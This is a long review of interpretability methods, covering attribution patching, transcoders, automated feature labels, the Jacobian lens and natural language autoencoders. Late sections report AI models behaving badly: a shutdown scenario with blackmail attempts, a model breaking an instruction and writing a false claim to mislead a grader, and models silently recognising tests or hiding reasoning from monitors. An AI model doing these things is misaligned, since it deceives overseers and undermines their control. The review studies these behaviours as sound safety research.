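In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways the estimate misses important components. The first occurs when attention weights are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and its score for "Mary" is 6 higher than for the other. The weight on "Mary" is 0.998 and hardly responds to small changes in the scores (its gradient is 0.0025). If a patch lowers that score difference by 7, attribution patching predicts that the weight will fall by 0.017, but it actually falls by 0.73.

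The second is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may add 2 to a logit directly and subtract 1.9 through later layers, a pattern that self-repair can produce. The true total effect is 0.1, but an estimate that puts the indirect effect at −2.0, an error of about 5%, gives a total effect of zero.

Kramár and colleagues dealt with the first problem by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only for the computation after it, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, they cut the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer. They also recommend using the estimates only to choose which components to patch exactly. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations,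 too many to patch individually. Patching random groups of the remaining components gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any missed effects.

These fixes do not make the estimates reliable everywhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects for the five components that mattered most on each task. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They traced most of it to nonlinear behaviour in later layers, so looking only at the patched component cannot correct it. Their own correction adds the next term of the expansion:

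M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H describes how the gradient changes, and computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and recalculate both terms at each step. In the attention example, the true fall is 0.73. The correction still predicts a fall of only 0.08 with one step, but predicts 0.75 with five.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
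|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Factual recall, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The error depends much more on the task than on the size of the model. The correction nearly removes the error in identifying indirect objects but barely helps with factual recall. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the factual tests replaced a token with a random one, which is a harsher change than swapping two names as in the indirect-object tests.

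Errors of this size can change which components a circuit includes. One head in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit ranked 7th by its true effect on the task but 27th by attribution patching, so a list of the top 20 heads would omit it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first to flag estimates that may be wrong. On Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

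### A multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues made the first serious attempt at circuit analysis on a model as large as Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how the model answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. The researchers could not have studied this ability in the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it seems to have been able to identify some answers but not match them to their letters.

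The logits are a sum of the components' outputs, so the researchers could measure the direct contribution of every head and MLP layer with one run per prompt. Of these 5,200 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter correct for the first question.

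They then worked out what some of the heads do. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct option to the final token. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching label, A, B, C or D, and copy that label to the output. They could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that the dimensions encode "Nth item in a list".

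The three dimensions encode list position in a partly general way, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D. If they encoded only list position, the compressed heads should work with any labels. With random capital letters, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

So the methods for locating components worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but it was hard to determine what those components compute. The study also covered only the end of the circuit, treated each MLP layer as one unit, and did not examine how the model identifies the correct option. Kamath and colleagues later studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features instead of whole heads, but they could not explain that step.

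### Training dictionaries and replacement models

Learned features are meant to be easier to interpret, but using them requires training a dictionary first. The table gives the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer. The first two rows are measured runs from *CLT-Forge*, and the other two are estimates by Ameisen and colleagues, which assume that the GPUs run at half their maximum speed.

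| Model | Training tokens | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 307 million | 141 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3 billion | 3,844 |

Between the last two rows, the model grows 4.5-fold and the compute needed to train the transcoders grows 18-fold, because the larger run also uses 2.5 times as many features and three times as much text. Training a network usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the two estimates imply transcoders of about 63 billion and 380 billion parameters, some 30 to 40 times as many as the models they approximate.

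A cross-layer transcoder is large because its features write to many layers. A feature in the first of 40 layers needs 40 output vectors, one for each layer it writes to, and a feature in the last layer needs one. The average is about half the number of layers, so if the number of features also grows in proportion to depth, the number of parameters grows with the square of the depth. Training a separate transcoder for each layer avoids this growth. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 hours on H200 GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the cross-layer design is still at least as good for the same compute, because it needs far fewer features in total to reach the same quality.

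Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, shows where computing requirements begin to limit what developers release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders and single-layer transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has at least 12 autoencoders, covering three locations, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. The developers trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger models have a substitute that links four selected layers and needs less compute.

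McDougall and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways. They used software that skips inactive features, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square, although the number of parameters still grows with the square. They also started multi-layer training from already trained single-layer dictionaries, leaving out features that duplicated ones from earlier layers. These savings could make cross-layer transcoders practical for larger models. It is less clear whether the money would be well spent, because McDougall and colleagues write that there is no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

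### Automated labels and what their scores miss

A dictionary is of little use until someone knows what its features represent, and nobody can read the examples for 34 million features, the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Language models therefore do most of the labelling:

1. Software collects passages on which the unit is strongly active.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a description.
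3. A language model that sees only the description predicts where the unit is active in new passages.
4. A score compares the predictions with the real activations.

For Gemma Scope 2, the model in step 3 sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Other systems predict how strongly the feature activates at each token and report the correlation between the predicted and real values.

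Both scores can be high even when a description is poor. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description fits all of these but also 2% of the rest. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the description scores 99%. In ordinary text, it would fit about 20 inactive passages for every active one. Correlation can mislead because the strongest activations dominate it. If a unit's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.87 even though the description missed the activation on the fourth token.

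Neither score measures how a unit affects the model's output, so a description of the "John" neuron could score well without mentioning John. Features of random networks have also received high scores, which is another reason to treat the scores with caution. Testing descriptions by ablating or strengthening the unit requires extra runs of the model for each description.

Newer systems use several AI agents to describe neurons and revise the descriptions. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one agent drafts a broad description of a neuron, a second splits it into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions into distinct meanings. A fourth rewrites each description for about five rounds, using the previous round's score as feedback. On selected layers of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rewriting raised the average correlation from 0.33–0.60 to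 0.39–0.66.

The gain is consistent, but a correlation of 0.66 accounts for only about 44% of the variation in activation. Liu and colleagues also found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, which seems to contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function. The method may explain part of the disagreement, since the agents are told to break descriptions apart and a clustering algorithm then groups the pieces.

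Liu and colleagues acknowledge that running several rounds for each neuron is expensive in very large models. Even at one cent per description, a single attempt at 34 million features would cost $340,000. Agents can also work on only the parts that matter for a given behaviour. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a system that interprets attribution graphs in this way. The evidence for it so far covers only Gemma-2-2B on short factual prompts, and the system does not model how attention moves information. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used went further by writing new text to test their own descriptions.

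### Who can examine the largest models

Patching and attribution require access to a model's internal activations, and attribution also requires its gradients. A service that returns only text provides neither, so outside researchers can apply these methods to a closed model only if its developer gives them access. With open weights, researchers don't need the developer's permission, but they still need enough hardware to run the model. At one byte per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek R1 fill 14 GPUs like the one in *Circuit-Diff* before any activations are stored.

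The interpretability company Goodfire has nonetheless worked on models of this size. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, it released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Because few independent researchers can run R1, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* also provides databases of the passages that activate each feature most. *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. The company collected 3 billion activations overnight and could change the model's features while it was reasoning. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are both mixture-of-experts models, so different parts of the network run on different tokens.

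Autoencoders at one or a few layers of a large model show which features are present, but tracing its circuits with an attribution graph requires transcoders for every layer. The open graph tools that Neuronpedia describes cover models such as Qwen3-4B, while the autoencoder work used a model more than 200 times larger.

| Access | What researchers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | Read and label features, but not test them | Goodfire's databases for DeepSeek R1 |
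| Hosted tools | Try new prompts and strengthen or weaken features the host offers | Neuronpedia |
| Weights and enough GPUs | Run any intervention and train new dictionaries | Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 |

Hosted tools spare researchers the cost of hardware. In October 2026, Neuronpedia offered search over 50 million features and other vectors, and its list of models included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. But a host can withdraw its service. Goodfire once gave the public access to features of Llama 3.3 70B through its own interface, but had deprecated the interface by February 2026, according to a notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. When a host withdraws an interface, experiments that depend on it may be impossible to repeat unless the host has also published the dictionary.

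### Whether larger models are harder to understand

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. That could happen because each part of a model becomes harder to read, because each behaviour uses more parts, or because there are more behaviours. The evidence differs for each of these explanations.

The largest human study of individual units was done on image networks. In 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reported more than 130,000 human responses to 767 units from nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and none of the nine models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. The newest models appeared to be harder to interpret, but they also differed in design, so this is weak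 evidence that size itself was the cause.

Liu and colleagues' results for language models appear to show the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of their three models, had about five meanings per neuron and the lowest scores, while Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had between two and three meanings per neuron. However, the models come from three different developers and differ in more than size, so the results cannot isolate the effect of size.

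Some structure gets cleaner in larger models. Ameisen and colleagues found the same families of addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in their smaller 18-layer model, but the smaller model's features were less precise. The smaller model also got 98.6% of the sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku. A model that has learned a better method may well be easier to describe, because the description doesn't have to include its mistakes. However, the researchers trained Haiku's largest transcoder on about 16 billion tokens and the smaller model's on about 3 billion, so Haiku's more precise features may partly reflect a better transcoder. The Chinchilla study is a more extreme case, since the smaller models had no working multiple-choice circuit to find.

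In inneratom-ai's pruning tests, larger models of the same family needed more neurons in total on each token. That total covers everything a model does at a token, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues' grammar circuits did. These results give little reason to think that a given simple behaviour becomes much harder to explain as models grow. But there is good reason to think that explaining a whole model does, because the explanation would have to cover more active parts and abilities that small models lack.

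### Cost per component and cost per explained behaviour

Attribution patching has made it very cheap to score a component, but a score is not an explanation. If researchers train a dictionary once and use it to study many behaviours, the average cost of each success is

cost per explained behaviour = D/(ns) + (c + h)/s

where D is the cost of training the dictionary, n is the number of behaviours they attempt, s is the share they manage to explain, c is the computing for one attempt and h is the time people spend on it.

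Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes 3,844 GPU-hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. If a quarter of attempts succeed, the share Lindsey and colleagues reported for their graphs, training takes about 15 GPU-hours per explained behaviour over 1,000 attempts and about nine GPU-minutes over 100,000. The time people spend per success does not fall as attempts increase. If someone needs two hours to read each graph, each success takes eight hours of work, and 100,000 attempts would occupy about 100 people for a year.

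The computation needed for each attempt also matters. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the computation for an attribution graph is proportional to the number of active features in the prompt. They evaluated only 260 prompts because graphs took so much computation to generate. For long prompts, they save time by starting at the output and tracing back through only the most influential features, but fewer attempts may succeed if the mechanism passes through features that the search never reaches.

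Agents could reduce h more than any of these savings if checking their descriptions takes less time than writing them. Researchers could measure how the total grows by taking a family of models that differ mainly in size and can all do the same task, such as indirect object identification. For each model, they would record the GPU-hours and working hours needed to produce a written description that predicts the effects of new interventions to a fixed accuracy. Repeating this with a task that only the larger models can do would show how much of the total comes from size and how much from the difficulty of the behaviour.

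## From one token to a long chain of reasoning

The methods so far explain single outputs, such as a name, a sum or a letter. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Explaining each token separately would take far too long and would still miss much of what causes the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

Suppose a trace ends with "so x = 7. The answer is 7." An attribution graph for the final "7" would probably show attention heads copying it from the previous sentence. That would be accurate, but the answer may depend on a method the model chose two thousand tokens earlier.

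### Causes that run through text

An activation at one token position can affect later output in two ways. Attention heads at later positions can read what the model computed at that position, or the activation can change which token the model writes, so that the model generates all later tokens from different text.

Attribution works for the route through attention. To attribute a whole passage y₁…yₙ that follows a prompt x, researchers can start from its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

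log p(y₁…yₙ | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

One backward pass from this sum estimates how much each activation contributed to the passage. But the calculation holds the written tokens fixed, so it leaves out any effect an activation has on later steps by changing which tokens the model writes.

A feature can have a large effect on the final answer through the text the model writes along the way. Suppose a feature raises the chance that a model writes "Let me check that" from 30% to 60%, and the model is right 90% of the time after checking and 40% of the time otherwise. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% with the feature and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% without it. The feature raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, yet ablating it while holding the text fixed may not change the probability of the final answer.

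An exact calculation would have to follow every possible continuation. Even two plausible tokens at each of 1,000 positions give about 10³⁰¹ continuations. Many of these also reach the same answer by different routes. If the model doesn't check its work at one point, it may do so a paragraph later, so a step that mattered in one trace may not be necessary for the answer.

### Resampling a trace from one sentence onward

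Researchers can estimate the effect of a sentence by sampling:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. Compare how often each answer occurs. Continuations from step 1 that begin with a sentence of the same meaning don't count, because they change nothing.

Paul Bogdan and colleagues used a version of this method in *Thought Anchors* (2025), with 100 continuations per sentence. The sentences with the largest effects typically set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step.

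Resampling needs no access to activations, but it takes many samples. With 100 continuations on each side, the 15-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 7 points, and a trace of 200 sentences needs about 20,000 continuations. Resampling also doesn't show how the model uses a sentence, only that the sentence matters.

A simpler version forces the model to begin its answer with given words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When the model had a clear preference, they made its answer begin with the other option. The model then argued for that option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. When they instead forced a factual error, or a choice that plainly contradicted the views of a person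 in the question, the model argued for the forced answer only 3% of the time. The effect of a written sentence therefore depends on whether the model treats it as a mistake. The model might also never have written the forced text on its own, a problem that resampling avoids.

### Grouping effects across tokens

To connect sentences to mechanisms, researchers can group effects that span many tokens. Bogdan and colleagues also stopped later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how the predictions changed within each later sentence, which produced a graph of sentences. A trace of 100 sentences has 4,950 sentence pairs, far fewer than the millions of edges a single attribution graph can have.

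Researchers can apply the same idea to circuits by computing a graph for every token in a sentence and adding up each feature's contributions. A feature that adds 0.3 to the logit of each of 20 tokens scores 6, which ranks it above a feature that adds 2 to the logit of a single token. If a feature promotes some tokens and suppresses others, its contributions can cancel in the sum, so the grouped graph should also report the sum of their absolute values. Each graph starts from text the model has already written, so researchers still need to resample to measure effects that pass through the text itself.

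### The Jacobian lens

Other methods give up tracing the mechanism and try to read what an activation represents. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed it to find the words a model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer l, they compute

J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

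Here h_l,t is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change in the first changes the second. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts, then read an activation h as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary.

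The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix. It works poorly in early layers, which may represent a concept in a different direction from the last layer. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and later layers usually turn this into (0, 1). The logit lens decodes (1, 0) as if it came from the last layer, while J_l first converts it to (0, 1). Because J_l is averaged over many prompts, it keeps the effects that an activation usually has and drops those specific to one text.

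Each token has its own J-lens vector, so researchers can also use the lens to change an activation. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each vector is present and exchange the two amounts, say 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual prompts with an unstated middle step, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

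The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8% later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The name of the paper comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the concepts in the J-lens have a similar role in language models, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. Their evidence is that models need these concepts for some tasks but not for others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text did not name, then swapped that language's J-lens vector for another's. One passage was in Spanish, and they swapped Spanish for French:

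| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. The model evidently uses other representations of the language to write and to notice a French sentence among Spanish ones.

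They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on two-step factual questions but barely affected it on multiple-choice tests or judgements of sentiment. On school mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to replace some of the computation that the model would otherwise do internally.

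Information also has to move between tokens, and the researchers identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Ablating these heads left 67% of the top 25 lens words in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% for random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But its success rate at reporting a concept that the researchers had inserted into an earlier part of the conversation fell from 54% to 9%. Single-token tests could easily miss heads like these, because the heads' effect may appear only much later in the text.

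### The J++ lens

A few noisy positions can spoil an average over many. If nine positions give a value of 1 and one gives −20, the average is −1.1. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, groups the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts.

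The J++ lens also borrows from another variant, the R-lens, which computes its Jacobians with RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to score neurons. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* reports that the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers. The J++ lens is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it revealed the unstated steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary. It needs the same swap tests as the original, because a cleaner list of words is not necessarily more accurate, especially if the learned weights favour readouts that people find sensible.

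### Turning activations into text and back

A list of single words cannot express "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English." Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks to describe activations in sentences:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model, receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z.
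2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads only z and predicts h.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate prediction, while the reconstructor learns to predict better from them.

Both networks are trained to minimise ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction of the activation h. The score is the share of the variation in activations that the predictions capture. It is about 0.3–0.4 after initial training on summaries written by Claude, and reaches 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

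The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

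In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and an attribution graph supported this. A reader could not have found that cause in the text before the answer, because the only result there was 492.

However, the training objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. If both networks learned to use "harbour" for an unrelated concept, reconstruction could be excellent even though the description was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage such codes by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They also tested for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only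 slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The verbalizer's explanations can be false even though they are in ordinary words. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. False claims remained common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. These checks work only for claims about the input, which people can read for themselves, because there is no comparable reference for claims about the model's reasoning.

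### Objections to the workspace paper

The researchers found that the concepts in the J-lens never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, points out that this figure doesn't measure the concepts' share of the model's dimensions or information. If one coordinate varies between −10 and 10 and another between −1 and 1, the second accounts for about 1% of the variance, but it determines the output if later layers use only that one.

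Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues have good evidence that this small part matters. They built vectors for unstated middle steps without using the lens, then split each into a part that J-lens vectors could express and a remainder, which carried most of the variance. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens concepts, the 28% fell to 6%.

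But the lens doesn't show everything the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text of a fixed width, it broke lines in about the right place, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Someone relying only on the lens during the first task could conclude that the model wasn't counting. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also become so automatic that the lens wouldn't show it.

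Anthropic asked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens can partly read it. He also raises several difficulties.

One objection is that swapping France for China might change "Paris" to "Beijing" simply because the vectors for countries and their capitals are similar. The swap would then alter the answer directly, with no middle step involved. If so, swapping countries and swapping capitals should work at the same depth, but the paper reports that swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's layers. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude. In Nanda's own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer always worked better on factual questions,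 and the poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda suggests that the questions may have been too easy, the model too weak or the replication flawed. Other results, including those on translation, did replicate, so the method isn't limited to Claude, but the evidence for hidden middle steps is much stronger for Claude.

Another difficulty arises in a test where Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the scenario, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". In 180 normal runs, the model wrote that the situation was a test 71% of the time and never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for these words, it wrote this 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Nanda objects that removing the vectors may simply stop the model from writing "test", and that what a model writes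 affects what it does next, so the effect may again come through the text.

The original runs give some evidence that silence about the test doesn't fully explain the 7% blackmail rate seen after the removal. In about 52 of them, the model didn't mention a test, and it never attempted blackmail in those runs. If silence alone produced the 7% rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be only about 2%. Nanda also takes the absence of blackmail in these runs as a sign that some of the effect is real. But the silent runs may have differed in other ways. A better control would block the model from mentioning a test while leaving its activations alone, then compare the blackmail rates.

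Overall, Nanda thinks the lens is good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them, partly because its false alarm rate is unknown. The same seems true of natural language autoencoders.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

These limits matter more as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. People can monitor a model by reading its written steps, and writing them helps the model on hard problems because a single pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of steps, while a model that reads its own text back can keep going. Nanda expects larger models to fit more steps into one pass, possibly including the most worrying ones, and doubts that monitoring written reasoning will work forever. Models that reason in vectors instead of text would be even harder to monitor, and heavy training to reason this way could also move their representations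 away from the words that these readouts depend on.

Researchers have already found small examples of reasoning that a model does not write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. In a training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its script saying that it had used none. According to the descriptions of its activations, it was trying to mislead a grader, but it wrote nothing about this in its output.

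The same method suggests that models often recognise tests without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports rates of 26% for problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations. A transcript counts if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentions an evaluation. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning one wrongly, the measure would wrongly count about 39% of transcripts. The low rate for real conversations therefore suggests that random errors are rare, but it is weaker evidence against systematic errors. A verbalizer could mention evaluations whenever a text resembles a benchmark problem, whether or not the model uses that information.

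### What would show that a readout is true

The best evidence so far comes from editing a readout and correctly predicting an effect that the edited words don't refer to. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say "penalty" instead of "reward" and added the resulting change to the model's activation, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. They also edited a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time, but this is weaker evidence because the edit could just have made the model more likely to say "mouse".

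In another such test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Its dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of honesty about invented software bugs, which involved no interruption. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more prominent in the J-lens. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, but left the score of the model without this training at 0.25. The words in the lens therefore corresponded to something that caused the improvement.

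Agreement between methods is weaker support. Nanda notes that the J-lens and natural language autoencoders both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so they could share errors. As with attribution graphs, measuring error rates requires models deliberately trained to use a hidden step and matched models without it. In one such test, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions for a model trained to exploit biases in its reward system, but never for an ordinary model. But such training may make a model represent the narrow subject it was trained on all the time, so subtler cases could be much harder to detect.

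For long reasoning, researchers could test lens readouts by comparing them with the effects of resampling the written reasoning. Before the model begins to write, they would check whether the lens already shows the final answer. If it does, and the readout is accurate, replacing written sentences should rarely change the answer, while swapping the internal answer should often change it. If the lens shows no answer, some of the written sentences should strongly affect the final answer. Researchers would have to record these predictions before sampling. They would also have to count every trace in which the lens showed no answer but the written reasoning did not affect the final answer, because the lens missed something in those cases.

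## How far the methods depend on the architecture

The Jacobian lens assumes that a model runs through a fixed series of different layers once for each token. Every other method also relies on some property of the standard Transformer, and many newer language models lack at least one of these properties. Barez and colleagues list transferring the methods to models other than Transformers as one of the field's open problems.

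| Method | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, direct contributions to a logit | Every layer adds its output to one running vector | Rarely, since the designs discussed here all keep a residual stream |
| Activation patching | The same components run with and without the patch | Mixture-of-experts models |
| Attribution patching | The output changes smoothly with each activation | Mixture-of-experts models |
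| Attention maps, query-key attribution | Separate heads read stored tokens with explicit weights | Mamba, RWKV and some layers of hybrid models |
| Attribution graphs | Attention patterns can be recorded and held fixed, and there is one next token to explain | State-space and diffusion models |
| Jacobian lens | Each layer runs once | Looped models |
| Resampling from a sentence onward | The model writes from left to right | Diffusion models |

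Sparse autoencoders depend least on the architecture, because they need only a collection of activation vectors. Researchers often try them first on a new architecture.

### Patching a mixture-of-experts model

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over their scores. If a researcher patches an earlier layer, the router receives a different vector and may select different experts. If it does, the measured effect combines the direct effect of the patch with the effect of switching experts.

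Suppose an early layer writes a number x to the residual stream and also adds x directly to the answer's logit. A later layer then runs one of two experts. If x is below 1, it runs expert A, which adds 2x to the logit. Otherwise it runs expert B, which adds 2x + 1.

1. Without a patch, x is 0.8, expert A runs and the logit is 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4.
2. A patch raises x to 1.2, expert B runs and the logit is 1.2 + 3.4 = 4.6. The total effect is 2.2.
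3. With the same patch but expert A forced to run, the logit is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. The effect is 1.2, so rerouting accounts for the other 1.0.

Attribution patching misses the rerouting. The logit rises by 3 per unit of x whichever expert runs, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Calculating gradients at more points between 0.8 and 1.2 gives the same estimate, because none of the gradients includes the jump at x = 1.

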